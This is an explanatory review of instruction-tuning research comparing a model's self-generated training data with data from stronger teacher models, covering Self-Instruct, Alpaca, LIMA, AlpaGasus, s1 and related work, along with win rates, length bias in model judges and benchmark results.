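# Instruction Tuning on a Model's Own Data or on a Stronger Teacher's: Which Works, at What Size and at What Cost

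## What is being compared and how a match is measured

Instruction tuning further trains a pretrained language model on pairs of instructions and good responses, so that it answers requests rather than just continuing text. It is a standard step in building a chat assistant. The responses can come from people, a stronger model, another model with public weights, or the model being trained. Researchers have compared these sources since 2022, and their results disagree. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what they held fixed and how they scored the outcome.

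A language model acquires most of its knowledge in pretraining, when it learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a very large body of text. After pretraining, it is called a base model. Given the line "How do I get candle wax out of a tablecloth?", a base model may well continue with more household questions, since web pages often do. Instruction tuning pairs the question with an answer, such as "Let the wax harden, scrape it off, then iron the cloth between two sheets of paper", and trains the model to produce the answer when given the question.

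The training minimises a loss, which Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Stronger Models are Not Always Stronger Teachers for Instruction Tuning*, write as

L(θ) = −(1/|D|) · Σ log p_θ(y | x)

The sum runs over every instruction x and response y in the dataset D, and p_θ(y | x) is the probability that the model, with parameters θ, assigns to the response. The loss is thus the average negative log-probability of the response given the instruction. Each token adds a penalty, which is about 0.1 if the model already gives the token a probability of 0.9 and about 4.6 if it gives it 0.01. A response close to what the student would have written anyway (one with high fit) therefore starts with a low loss. The formula does not depend on who wrote y or whether y is true, so training fits the model to wrong answers just as it does to right ones. This is why the choice of author and the filtering of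 the data matter so much.

### Who wrote the data, and how much of it there is

Whether a model's own data can replace a teacher's is a separate question from whether a small dataset can replace a large one. People often confuse the two, partly because both substitutions save money.

The best-known experiments differ in what they compare and how they measure a match. In Self-Instruct, from 2022, GPT-3 wrote its own training examples. Alpaca, from 2023, used much the same method, but a stronger OpenAI model wrote the examples for a smaller model to train on. LIMA tested 1,000 examples that people had written or selected, AlpaGasus kept only the highest-graded examples from Alpaca, and s1 used 1,000 worked solutions from a Google reasoning model. In Humpback, a model wrote instructions to go with existing web text. SelfCodeAlign trained code models on their own tested solutions, SPIN compared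 a model's answers with reference answers, and Dromedary had a model answer using a short list of written principles. Magpie generated both instructions and answers with open chat models.

| Who wrote the data | About 10,000 examples or fewer | Tens of thousands | 100,000 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | LIMA | | |
| A stronger model (teacher) | AlpaGasus, s1 | Alpaca | GPT-4's answers in the twenty-teacher comparison |
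| Another open-weight model | | | Magpie; the open models in the twenty-teacher comparison |
| The student itself, wholly or partly | | Self-Instruct, Humpback, SelfCodeAlign, SPIN | Dromedary |

Adding more data from the same source can improve a model only slightly. In *MAGPIE*, Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) trained the same base model, Meta's Llama-3-8B, once on 300,000 unfiltered examples from one open chat model and once on 3 million from the same source. The length-controlled win rate, a chat score out of 100, was 22.0 with the smaller set and 23.0 with the larger. The same base model scored 9.1 when trained on GenQA, a public dataset of 6.5 million conversations.

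### What a comparison holds fixed

A clean comparison of a model's own data with a teacher's would change only which model wrote the data. In practice, experimenters have to choose which to hold constant among the base model, the instructions, the number of examples, and the compute spent producing them, and that choice can determine which data gives better results.

An experiment that trains only one base model can find a different best teacher depending on which base model it uses. Xu and colleagues gave the same 100,000 instructions to twenty models and trained five small base models on each set of answers. Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-72B were the strongest teachers overall, but the base model Gemma-2-2B did best on answers from its own chat version.

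The instructions matter at least as much. In one of the *MAGPIE* experiments, Llama-3-8B-Instruct generated two sets of 100,000 examples, one with the Self-Instruct recipe and one with Magpie's. The same base model, fine-tuned on each set, had a length-controlled win rate of 7.2% with the Self-Instruct data and 20.2% with the Magpie data. Xu and colleagues attribute the gap to Self-Instruct's instructions, which stayed too close to the patterns of the seed data. When a study compares a teacher's dataset with a self-generated one that has different instructions, part of the measured difference may come from the instructions.

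Which model's data trains better students can depend on whether the comparison uses equal numbers of solutions or equal compute. Generating a token takes about 2P arithmetic operations for a model with P parameters, so a 9-billion-parameter model can generate three solutions with the compute a 27-billion-parameter model uses for one. In *Smaller, Weaker, Yet Better*, Bansal, Hosseini and colleagues (2024) had Gemma2-27B and Gemma2-9B solve mathematics problems, discarded every solution with a wrong final answer, and trained three students on the rest. The 27B model's data produced better students when each model supplied one solution per problem, but the 9B model's data produced better results on the MATH benchmark when it supplied three solutions for every one from the 27B model. The relative gain from using the 9B model's data instead of the 27B model's was 6% for a separate 7B student,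 3.8% for the 9B model trained on its own output, and 5.8% for the 27B model.

The extra samples solved more of the problems (11% more at the low budget) and gave more distinct solutions to each. They also included more cases of a right answer reached by wrong reasoning (7% more by human inspection), but the students trained on them did not show a higher rate of such errors. This result depends on having an answer key. When Bansal and colleagues removed the key and either skipped the filter or used a model to grade the answers, the 27B model's data was slightly better. But in the same test with Google's Gemini models, the Flash model, sampled 35 times for the price of one answer from the Pro model, still supplied the better data without a key.

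Even with the numbers roughly equal, "the model's own data" can mean several things. *Self-Distillation Zero*, from 2026, includes a test on Countdown, a puzzle in which the solver combines given numbers to reach a target. *Self-Distillation Zero* (2026) reports these success rates on a single attempt for Qwen2.5-7B after training:

| Source of the training solutions | Success on one attempt |
|---|---|
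| Its own first attempts, filtered for correctness | 0.552 |
| A 70B Llama model | 0.605 |
| GPT-4o | 0.617 |
| Its own revisions of its attempts, filtered for correctness | 0.630 |

The student's data thus ranked both last and first, depending on how the student produced them. A stronger teacher can also lead to much better results. *Reducing the Costs of Proof Synthesis on Rust Systems* (2026) used the same data pipeline with two teachers to train a model that writes correctness proofs for Rust programs. With up to 100 attempts per task, the student solved 39% of tasks after training on data from Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 15% after training on data from the lighter o4-mini.

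### Win rates, pass@1 and knowledge tests

Open-ended requests have no answer key, so most chat comparisons rely on a judge. The win rate is the share of test prompts on which the judge prefers a model's answer to a reference model's. The judge is usually a language model. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) helped establish this method by showing that win rates from model judges closely followed those from human votes. AlpacaEval 2, which many of the experiments use, has 805 instructions, with GPT-4 Turbo as both the reference and the judge. Arena-Hard has 500 harder instructions. A model that equals the reference scores 50, so a small student that scores 20 may still be good. Scores against different references are not comparable.

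The length-controlled win rate is an attempt to remove the effect of long answers. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, fit a regression to the judge's verdicts:

P(m preferred to b) = logistic[ (θ_m − θ_b) + φ · tanh(Δ / σ) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) · γ_x ]

In this formula, m is the model under test and b is the reference. The first term is their overall difference in strength. In the second term, Δ is the difference in length between the two answers and σ is the standard deviation of that difference across prompts. The tanh function flattens out, so very large differences in length have little more effect than large ones. The third term accounts for the difficulty γ_x of each instruction. Setting the length term to zero and averaging over the instructions gives an estimate of the win rate the model would have had if its answers were as long as the reference's.

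Tasks with a checkable answer need no judge. Pass@1 is the share of programming problems that a model solves in a single attempt, as checked by tests; mathematics papers use the same name for the share of correct final answers. If c of M sampled solutions to a problem are correct, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

pass@k = 1 − C(M − c, k) / C(M, k)

where C(n, k) counts the ways to choose k items from n. For k = 1 this is simply c/M. Knowledge and mathematics tests work in the same spirit: MMLU asks multiple-choice questions across academic subjects, and GSM8K sets school-level word problems.

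### Model judges and long answers

Prompting a model to write longer answers can greatly raise its raw win rate. GPT-4 Turbo's win rate against its own ordinary answers rose from 22.9% when Dubois and colleagues asked it to be concise to 64.3% when they asked it to be as detailed as possible. Claude 2.1, a weaker model, scored 24.4% when told to be detailed, higher than GPT-4 Turbo when told to be concise. Controlling for length narrowed GPT-4 Turbo's range to between 41.9% and 51.6%. It also raised the rank correlation between AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between two anonymous models, from 0.94 to 0.98.

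People also prefer longer answers, so a model judge's length bias is how much more often it chooses them than people do. Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *PRIMEAPE*, compared twelve model judges with human annotators in seven languages. Ten of the twelve chose the longer answer more often than the annotators did, with averages of 64.9% of comparisons for the judges and 60.2% for the annotators. For overall quality, the difference was zero when the two answers were of similar length and 9.1 points when one was at least twice as long as the other. Longer answers also differ in content, so these figures do not isolate the effect of length.

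*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) ran a more controlled test, expanding answers to nearly three times their length so that a fair judge should call a tie. Llama 3.3-70B and the two Gemini judges favoured the padded version, GPT-4o was neutral, and Claude Sonnet 4 leaned towards the shorter one. Length bias therefore depends on the judge. Formatting had a larger effect. Four of the five judges strongly preferred answers in markdown, with headings and bullet points, to the same content in plain prose, while two human annotators chose the markdown only 57% of the time.

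These biases affect comparisons between data sources because a student picks up the length and layout of the answers it trains on. In the twenty-teacher comparison, a 4B student averaged 16.2 on two chat benchmarks after training on Qwen2.5-72B's answers and 5.7 after training on GPT-4's. Xu and colleagues suspect that GPT-4's answers led to a lower score because they were shorter. Yet the length-controlled scores alone showed a similar gap, 19.2 against 6.6, so either length was not the main cause or the correction did not work. The correction may have failed, since *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that the regression needs both long and short answers from a model to estimate the effect of length, and AlpacaEval does not check that it has them. Length control also does not protect against deliberate gaming. *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*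 (2024) obtained a length-controlled win rate of 86.5 with one fixed, irrelevant reply to every instruction.

### Why a chat match need not be a match in ability

The judge's verdict on an answer depends only weakly on whether the answer is correct. In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) altered a Magpie-trained model's answers in one respect at a time. Making one important fact in each answer false lowered the model's Arena-Hard score by 13%. Compressing the answers, with instructions to keep every factual claim, lowered it by 63%.

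The same paper shows that the choice of test can reverse the ranking of two datasets. Llama-3-8B scored 18.0 on Arena-Hard after training on Magpie data and 4.3 after training on the Tulu mixture of public instruction datasets. On tests with known answers, Tulu led by 25.5 to 23.6 on world knowledge, 43.8 to 36.6 on instruction following and 50.6 to 43.9 on safety.

Magpie's evaluation shows a similar split. Llama-3-8B trained on Magpie's best filtered dataset reached a length-controlled win rate of 25.1%, slightly above the 22.9% of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Meta's official chat version, which was trained on more than 10 million examples. But on GSM8K the Magpie model solved 47.9% of the problems, while Meta's solved 71.7%. Xu and colleagues attribute the shortfall to the small share of reasoning problems in their data. The same pattern appeared in early work with model judges. In 2023 Vicuna-13B,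 an open model that imitated ChatGPT's conversations, did noticeably worse against GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in reasoning, mathematics and coding than in other categories.

Chat scores measure which answers readers prefer, and for some products that is what matters. But a claim that cheap data "match" a teacher's applies only to what was tested. The claim is strongest when both a judged win rate and a test with known answers support it.

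### When there is no stronger teacher

Most developers can train on a stronger teacher's output if they can afford it and have permission, but the developer of the strongest model has no stronger teacher to use. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta's 8B and 70B models improved markedly at coding when trained on data from a larger model, while the 405B model gained nothing from its own output in early experiments and sometimes got worse. Meta then ran the generated programs against tests and fed the results back, which gave the model an external check on correctness.

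This case matters to alignment researchers because human feedback, the usual substitute for a teacher, may not always be enough. *An Overview of Large Language Models for Statisticians* (2025) argues that models at or above human level in some field may need feedback beyond what people can give. Developers already use models to write training data about the models' own behavior. *Claude's new constitution*, which describes how Anthropic's model should behave, states that Claude uses the document to construct several kinds of synthetic training data. *GATES* (2026) warns that naive training on a model's own answers can reinforce systematic errors, and avoids this by giving the teacher copy of the model a document that the student copy cannot see.

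Recent results suggest that lacking a stronger teacher is less of a handicap than it once seemed. In pretraining, *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026) found that distillation from a weaker model can improve a stronger one. *On-Policy Self-Training* (2026) used only self-generated data to raise the MMLU score of Gemma 4 E2B, a small open model, by 10.2 points when the model answered without a reasoning step. On average across the paper's benchmarks, the method achieved 88% of the gain from a supervised version of the same training.

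## Self-Instruct and Alpaca: one recipe with and without a stronger model

In December 2022, *Self-Instruct* (Wang, Kordi and colleagues, 2022) trained the largest version of OpenAI's GPT-3, a base model with 175 billion parameters, on its own instructions and answers. The main experiment used no stronger model, but Alpaca used one three months later. These two projects and their follow-ups show fairly directly what a teacher adds.

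### How GPT-3 wrote its own training data

The recipe starts from 175 seed tasks that the researchers and their labmates wrote by hand, each with one instruction and one worked example. In 25 of them the answer comes from a short list of labels, which makes them classification tasks. Data generation then has four steps:

1. A program draws eight instructions from the pool, six by people and two that GPT-3 wrote earlier, and numbers them as a list of tasks. GPT-3 continues the list from the ninth task.
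2. GPT-3 sorts each new instruction into classification or not, after seeing 31 sorted examples.
3. GPT-3 writes an input and then an output for each instruction. In classification tasks this order gave lopsided data. For a task about spotting grammatical errors, for instance, GPT-3 mostly wrote correct sentences. There it writes the label first and then an input to fit it.
4. A filter drops near-duplicates, tasks that mention images or graphs, examples that give the same input different outputs, and outputs that merely repeat the input.

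The test for near-duplicates uses ROUGE-L, a measure of how many words two texts share in the same order. In its usual balanced form, for texts of m and n words,

ROUGE-L = 2 · LCS / (m + n)

where LCS is the length of the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. A new instruction joins the pool only if it scores below 0.7 against every instruction already there.

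This process produced 52,445 instructions and 82,439 instances (an instance is an output with its input, if the task needs one). The filter does not check whether answers are correct. When one of the researchers reviewed 200 examples, 92% of the instructions described a valid task, but 58% of the outputs were correct and 54% of the examples were valid in every part.

Training on this flawed data still raised GPT-3's score from 6.8 to 39.9 on the main test, a set of 119 conventional language-processing tasks from the Super-NaturalInstructions (SuperNI) benchmark. The score measures an answer's similarity to a reference answer, using ROUGE-L on a scale of 0 to 100. InstructGPT-001, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had tuned on human demonstrations and private user data, scored 40.8.

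Much of that gain probably came from learning the format. Untuned GPT-3 tended to produce irrelevant, repetitive text and did not stop where it should, and ROUGE-L penalises extra words heavily. If the reference is "Paris", the answer "The capital of France is Paris" scores 29 out of 100. Examples with wrong answers can still teach a model to reply briefly and stop.

Wang and colleagues therefore also wrote 252 instructions closer to everyday use, such as drafting emails and writing programs, and graded the answers themselves without knowing which model had produced them. The self-trained GPT-3's share of acceptable answers, including those with minor flaws, was 5 percentage points below InstructGPT-001's. The newer InstructGPT-002 and 003 did better still.

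### More of GPT-3's answers, or better ones

Self-Instruct used the 252 instructions in two further experiments to test whether GPT-3 needed more data or better data. One trained GPT-3 on subsets of the training data of different sizes. Quality rose with the number of training instructions but almost levelled off after 16,000, less than a third of the total. On SuperNI it levelled off after a few hundred, which fits the idea that the benchmark mostly rewarded format.

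In the other experiment, InstructGPT-003, the best general-purpose model then available, rewrote the output of every example but left GPT-3's instructions and inputs unchanged. GPT-3 trained on the rewritten data did 10% better than GPT-3 trained on its own outputs.

This is an early direct measurement of what a teacher adds, because only the model that generated the answers changed, while the base model, instructions, inputs and number of examples stayed the same. The flat curve also suggests that more GPT-3 examples of the same quality would not have closed the gap.

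The 10% gain reflects only the teacher's answers, since GPT-3 still wrote the questions. About four in ten of the original outputs were wrong, so some of the gain may come from removing errors, and an accurate filter might have achieved part of it. The teacher was also a GPT-3 model that OpenAI had trained further, so its advantage need not have come from greater size or broader pretraining.

### Alpaca and GPT-4's answers

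*Alpaca* (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, 2023) gave the same 175 seeds to text-davinci-003, OpenAI's name for InstructGPT-003. This time the stronger model wrote both the instructions and the answers, through a simpler pipeline. The Stanford team then trained LLaMA-7B, a small base model from Meta, on the resulting 52,000 examples. In a blind comparison on the everyday instructions from Self-Instruct, the trained model beat text-davinci-003 by 90 wins to 89.

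Alpaca's tie with its teacher surprised the team, but it is weak evidence that the 7B model was as able as the teacher. The five student authors judged the outputs themselves, and they noted that Alpaca stated falsehoods often, and more often than its teacher. For example, it gave Dar es Salaam as the capital of Tanzania. *Orca* (2023), which later trained a model on GPT-4's explanations, criticises Alpaca and similar work for limited evaluations that overstated the benefits. The tie also doesn't show what the teacher added, because Alpaca differed from Self-Instruct in the model it trained and in its pipeline, as well as in the model that wrote the data.

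Peng, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Instruction Tuning with GPT-4*, made a cleaner comparison by keeping Alpaca's 52,000 instructions, base model and training schedule and replacing the answers with GPT-4's. Crowd workers found the new model more helpful in 54% of comparisons and Alpaca in 20%. Most comparisons on honesty and harmlessness were ties, with Alpaca slightly ahead. The workers also rated the new 7B model about level with GPT-4, but a test with GPT-4 as the judge showed a gap between them. The human comparison may therefore have missed real differences in ability.

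Two other teams each trained one small base model on several of these datasets. *Harnessing the Power of David against Goliath* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) used LLaMA-7B, and *Ensemble-Instruct* (Lee, Sultan and colleagues, 2023) used Pythia-1.4B. LongForm, in the table below, is a benchmark whose reference answers are about fifty times as long as SuperNI's. Its metric, METEOR, also measures word overlap.

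| Training data | Author of the answers | LLaMA-7B on SuperNI | LLaMA-7B on LongForm | Pythia-1.4B on SuperNI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 9.9 | 13.2 | 9.8 |
| Self-Instruct | GPT-3 | 37.6 | 10.5 | 34.4 |
| Alpaca | text-davinci-003 | 38.6 | 14.1 | 33.4 |
| Alpaca's instructions, new answers | GPT-4 | 30.2 | 15.8 | not tested |

On long answers, students did better when a stronger model had written their training data. On short answers, replacing GPT-3's data with Alpaca's raised one student's score by a point and lowered the other's by a point, and training on GPT-4's answers lowered LLaMA-7B's score by eight points. The metric probably explains much of that drop. On another benchmark scored by ROUGE-L, Peng and colleagues found that the student trained on GPT-4's answers often gave the right short answer but added words to sound conversational. Human graders, who could ignore the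 extra words, preferred the stronger model's answers in both this experiment and the Self-Instruct one.

Neither LLaMA nor Pythia generated any of this data. Even GPT-3, the weakest model in the table used to generate it, was far larger than either.

### Why the recipe failed with small open models

Self-Instruct warned that its method might work best for large models. Researchers wanted to use smaller, open models because GPT-3 was available only through OpenAI's paid service, and OpenAI's terms restricted what others could train on its models' output.

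The hardest step for smaller models was inventing an input and a matching output. For 100 instructions that needed an input, Lee and colleagues counted how many valid examples each model produced. Falcon-40B, a base model, produced 72; a 20B chat model produced 40; and Flan-UL2, a 20B model tuned on existing language tasks, produced none. When two 20B models followed the original recipe, 84% of the resulting tasks needed no input, compared with 44% of GPT-3's examples. Pythia-1.4B scored 28.5 on SuperNI after training on the 20B models' data, 25.6 after training on Falcon's, and 34.4 after training on GPT-3's.

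*Ensemble-Instruct* fixed the recipe in two stages. The first separated tasks that need an input from tasks that do not, and gave each group a simpler prompt with examples of that type only. This alone raised the score with Falcon's data from 25.6 to 34.4. Data from Falcon, a 40B open model, thus matched GPT-3's data on this test, with 31,000 examples instead of 83,000.

In the second stage, two more models answered each task. The program measured the ROUGE-L similarity between each pair of the three answers, discarded the task if any pair had almost nothing in common, and otherwise kept an answer from the closest pair. The score rose to 37.1 with Falcon's data and reached 38.3 with the 20B models' data.

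The second gain is less convincing than the first. It appeared only when the helpers were instruction-tuned models; with base models as helpers, the score for Falcon's data fell to 32.9. The tuned helpers had also been trained on material from SuperNI, the benchmark used for the test, and the two Flan models among them scored above 70 on it. On the 252 everyday instructions, MPT-7B, another open base model, reached a ROUGE-L score of only 22.1 with the repaired data, compared with 20.6 and 21.6 with the two unrepaired datasets.

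The problem was worse at 7B. *David against Goliath* could not get good data from LLaMA-7B by prompting alone, so it first trained the model to generate instruction data, using examples that did not come from closed models. Even then, Alpaca's procedure yielded only 30 usable examples an hour on one A100 GPU, so a dataset the size of Alpaca's would take 72 days.

The team's solution was to start from the answers. They took 13,500 passages from Wikipedia and other web text, and LLaMA-7B, trained on the 175 seeds in reverse, wrote several candidate instructions for each. Their filter kept the instruction

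I* = argmin over I of ppl(O | I)

where O is the passage and ppl is its perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token. The filter therefore chose the instruction that made the passage most probable, that is, the one that gave it the highest fit.

LLaMA-7B scored 18.0 on LongForm after training on the unfiltered data and 21.0 after training on the filtered data. It scored 16.2 when text-davinci-003 wrote the instructions for the same passages. A 7B model was therefore good enough to write the instructions when existing text supplied the answers.

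This did not help with short answers. On SuperNI, the model trained on web passages scored 8.8, below untuned LLaMA-7B. The team reached 45.0 by taking answers from SuperNI's own training tasks and using a generator trained on SuperNI instructions. That was slightly higher than the 44.0 from the original human-written instructions, but it does not show that a 7B model can invent such tasks from a few seeds. Trained on both kinds of data, the model slightly outscored Alpaca when GPT-4 judged 70 questions, none of them on coding or mathematics.

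### The recipe in 2025

*Evolution without Large Models* (2025) reports that most versions of the recipe still depended on powerful closed models. In *REFINE-AF*, Roy, Ray and colleagues (2025) tried the recipe again with LLaMA 2 7B, LLaMA 2 13B and Mistral 7B, and added reinforcement learning, in which a model generates text and training makes high-scoring text more likely. Each model generated inputs and outputs, and the reward was a weighted sum of automatic ratings for overall quality, naturalness, coherence and understandability. Understandability had a negative weight, to favour more complex text. The reward did not compare outputs with known correct answers.

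Each model then wrote 15,000 instructions with examples, and the team trained the base models on them. The new data beat plain Self-Instruct data on about 65% of the SuperNI tasks, but the average gains were tiny:

| Model | Self-Instruct | REFINE-AF |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B | 6.04 | 6.16 |
| LLaMA 2 13B | 6.44 | 6.61 |
| Mistral 7B | 6.00 | 6.13 |

All these scores are below the 6.8 of untuned GPT-3 in 2022 and far below the 37.6 that LLaMA-7B reached with GPT-3's data. A reviewer judged 58% to 65% of the generated outputs correct, at least as high a share as in GPT-3's data, so bad answers do not seem to fully explain the low scores. The trained models may have written answers that were too long for ROUGE-L, as untuned GPT-3 did, though Roy and colleagues do not test this. Generation was also slow: the 15,000 instructions took about 20 days on one A100, or 31 an hour.

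*CoT-Self-Instruct* (Yu, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2025) got much larger gains by having the model write out its reasoning, called a chain of thought (CoT), before producing a task. The seeds were 893 of the s1 questions. Qwen3-4B read two seeds, wrote a new question of similar difficulty and solved it step by step. It then attempted the question several more times without seeing that solution, and a filter discarded the question if the most common answer differed from the original one.

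The student was Qwen3-4B-Base, the base version of the writer. Reinforcement learning rewarded the student when its final answer matched the writer's. The student was not trained to imitate the written solutions. The scores below are average pass@1 over three mathematics tests and one science test.

| Training questions and answers | Number | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| No training | | 36.1 |
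| s1 questions, answers from DeepSeek-R1 | 893 | 44.6 |
| Self-Instruct, no reasoning | 5,000 | 42.7 |
| Self-Instruct, reasoning for the answer only | 5,000 | 49.5 |
| CoT-Self-Instruct | 5,000 | 53.0 |
| CoT-Self-Instruct, filtered | 2,926 | 57.2 |

DeepSeek-R1 is a much larger reasoning model, yet its answers to the s1 questions produced a weaker student, which scored 44.6. The number of questions does not explain this, because training on 893 filtered synthetic questions still gave 54.2. The questions mattered more here than which model answered them. When Qwen3-4B answered the s1 questions instead of R1, the score fell only to 43.8.

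However, the student, a base model, scored lower when trained on its own answers than on Qwen3-4B's. On 5,000 questions written by Qwen3-4B, it averaged 53.4 with Qwen3-4B's answers and 42.5 with the student's own. This resembles the 2022 test in which InstructGPT-003 rewrote GPT-3's outputs, except that Qwen3-4B was the same size as the student and differed only in post-training. Keeping only questions on which at least half of the student's attempts agreed raised the average to just 44.6. When the student wrote both the questions and the answers, it averaged 42.1, still six points better than with no training.

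For open-ended requests, Yu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on its own answers, without any written reference answers. The model answered each prompt 64 times, a separate reward model scored the answers, and training made the preferred ones more likely than the rejected ones. Averaged over AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, the trained model scored 46.8 with prompts from real users, 47.4 with Self-Instruct prompts and 53.9 with prompts written after reasoning. Filtering with the reward model raised the score to 50.7 with the users' prompts and to 54.7 with those written after reasoning.

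## LIMA, AlpaGasus and s1: small sets of chosen examples

Because better answers had helped GPT-3 more than extra ones, several teams tested how few carefully chosen examples would be enough. About a thousand could produce a good chat assistant. Models trained on sets of that size also did surprisingly well on competition mathematics, although those trained on much larger sets from a strong teacher did better still.

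### A thousand examples for a chat assistant

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained the largest LLaMA base model, with 65 billion parameters, on 1,000 examples. They took 400 answers from Stack Exchange's question-and-answer sites, 200 articles from the how-to site wikiHow, and 150 stories and poems from a Reddit writing forum. They wrote another 200 prompts and answers themselves, in the tone of a helpful assistant, and took the remaining 50 examples from Super-NaturalInstructions. They used a Stack Exchange answer only if it was the top answer to its question, scored at least 10, was between 1,200 and 4,096 characters long, and avoided the first person.

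Crowd workers then compared LIMA's answers to 300 new prompts with those of other models. They preferred LIMA's answer, or saw no real difference, in 43% of comparisons with GPT-4, 46% with Claude, 58% with Google's Bard and 65% with text-davinci-003. They preferred GPT-4's answer in the other 57% of its comparisons. LIMA also did better than a copy of LLaMA-65B that the team had trained on Alpaca's 52,000 examples. LIMA's training answers were long, averaging about 685 tokens, which may explain part of that lead.

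Smaller experiments with LLaMA-7B varied one factor at a time, with ChatGPT grading the helpfulness of responses from 1 to 6. Filtering Stack Exchange answers for quality and style raised the grade by half a point when the training set was held at 2,000 examples. Stack Exchange's varied questions also worked better than the same number of wikiHow articles, whose prompts are all how-to questions. But training on 16 times as many filtered Stack Exchange examples did not clearly improve the grade.

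Zhou and colleagues explain these results with the superficial alignment hypothesis, which is that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and later tuning mainly teaches it which style and format to use with people. Their strongest evidence comes from conversations. LIMA had no dialogues in its training data, and it failed in 15 of 42 turns. After the team added 30 dialogues, it failed in 1 of 46, and the share of excellent replies rose from 45% to 76%. Thirty dialogues can hardly teach a model to converse from scratch, so LIMA probably had most of the ability already.

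LIMA was still less reliable than commercial products. It responded safely to 24 of 30 sensitive prompts, but to only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent. Writing and choosing the examples also took a lot of work, which the team thought would be hard to scale up.

### AlpaGasus: discarding most of Alpaca

Chen, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AlpaGasus*, used a model's grades instead of human selection. ChatGPT rated the accuracy of every response in the Alpaca dataset from 0 to 5, and the team kept the set

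S = {x ∈ V : G(x) ≥ 4.5}

where V is the full dataset of 52,002 examples and G(x) is ChatGPT's grade for example x. Only 9,229 examples passed, or about 18%. The team trained LLaMA-7B and LLaMA-13B on them with Alpaca's original settings.

GPT-4 judged the new models better than those trained on the full dataset on all four sets of test prompts. Three people also compared the 13B models on 160 prompts, and the model trained on filtered data won 63, lost 33 and tied 64. Training the 7B model took 14 minutes instead of 80.

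The smaller dataset did better because of the quality of its examples. A random sample of 9,000 Alpaca examples produced a weaker model than the filtered 9,000. Training on all 9,000 filtered examples worked better than training on 3,000 or 6,000 of them, and it took about 6,000 to match the full Alpaca set. Lowering the threshold to 4.0 kept 39,000 examples and produced a model about as good as the original Alpaca.

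Training on the filtered data gave higher scores on three of four benchmarks with known answers, but always by less than a point. On the fourth, MMLU, the full dataset did better, by 40.9 to 38.8 for the 7B model and 47.9 to 46.1 for the 13B. So some of the discarded examples may have helped with academic knowledge even though ChatGPT graded them poorly. AlpaGasus also did not reduce the need for stronger models, since it used ChatGPT as a grader in addition to Alpaca's original teacher.

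### ChatGPT's style without its knowledge

Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) found in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* that training on a large amount of teacher data made students sound like their teacher without making them as able, as one would expect if tuning mostly teaches style. They trained GPT-2, LLaMA-7B and LLaMA-13B on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT conversations and answers, most of which people had posted online. About 70 crowd workers then compared the students with ChatGPT on 255 prompts.

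The workers rated about 70% of the best student's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. But their ratings soon stopped rising as the team added data, and scores on MMLU, coding and factual questions stayed flat or fell. Natural Questions, a test of short factual questions, shows the problem most clearly. ChatGPT scored 31 on it, and the students scored as follows:

| Training data | LLaMA-7B | LLaMA-13B |
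|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 20 |
| Broad ChatGPT data | 10 | 15 |
| 6,000 questions and answers that ChatGPT wrote to resemble the test | 22 | 27 |

The students did pick up ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered a prompt with a list, untuned LLaMA also wrote a list 13% of the time, and the student trained on the most data did so 81% of the time. ChatGPT's own second answer was a list 83% of the time. The share of answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%, the same as ChatGPT's. Gudibande and colleagues argue that crowd workers without expert knowledge mistook confident, tidy answers for correct ones.

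Part of the drop on Natural Questions may also come from style, because its exact-match scoring, like ROUGE-L, penalises chatty answers. Style would not explain why the students failed to improve on MMLU, which is multiple-choice. Moving to a larger base model raised scores much more than adding data did. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that broad imitation could close the gap only with an enormous amount of data or a much better base model. But imitation worked much better on a narrow task, as the last row of the table shows.

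### Reasoning from a thousand problems

Reasoning looked like a harder test for small datasets, because a long solution has to be right at every important step, however well it is laid out. Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, nevertheless trained a reasoning model on 1,000 problems. The worked reasoning came from Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, which writes out a long line of thought before it answers. The team chose the problems in four steps:

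1. They collected 59,029 questions from 16 sources, over half of them mathematics problems from websites, and had Gemini write reasoning and an answer for each.
2. They removed failed requests and badly formatted questions, which left 51,581.
3. They discarded every question that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct or Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct could solve, because it was probably too easy. This left 24,496.
4. They repeatedly picked a subject area at random and then a question from it, favouring questions with long reasoning.

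The final set covered 50 subject areas, and 384 of its questions skipped some of the filtering because the team trusted their sources. The team did not require the answers to be correct, and an automatic grader accepted only 53.6% of them. They wanted the student to learn the reasoning process, which can be useful even when the final answer is wrong.

The student was Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, and training took 26 minutes on 16 H100 GPUs. The table gives its scores on AIME24 (30 hard problems from a 2024 American school competition), MATH500 (500 easier competition problems) and GPQA Diamond (198 PhD-level science questions). The last row is for a 32B Qwen model that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained on 800,000 examples, mostly from its reasoning model R1. DeepSeek reported the scores in that row.

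| Training examples | AIME24 | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.7 | 84.0 | 49.0 |
| 1,000 at random | 36.7 | 90.6 | 52.0 |
| 1,000 spread evenly over subjects | 26.7 | 91.2 | 54.6 |
| 1,000 chosen by s1's method | 50.0 | 93.0 | 57.6 |
| All 59,000 | 53.3 | 92.8 | 58.1 |
| DeepSeek's 800,000 | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |

The team also tried the 1,000 questions with the longest reasoning. That set gave the highest GPQA score of the small sets, 59.6, but the lowest MATH500 score, 90.4.

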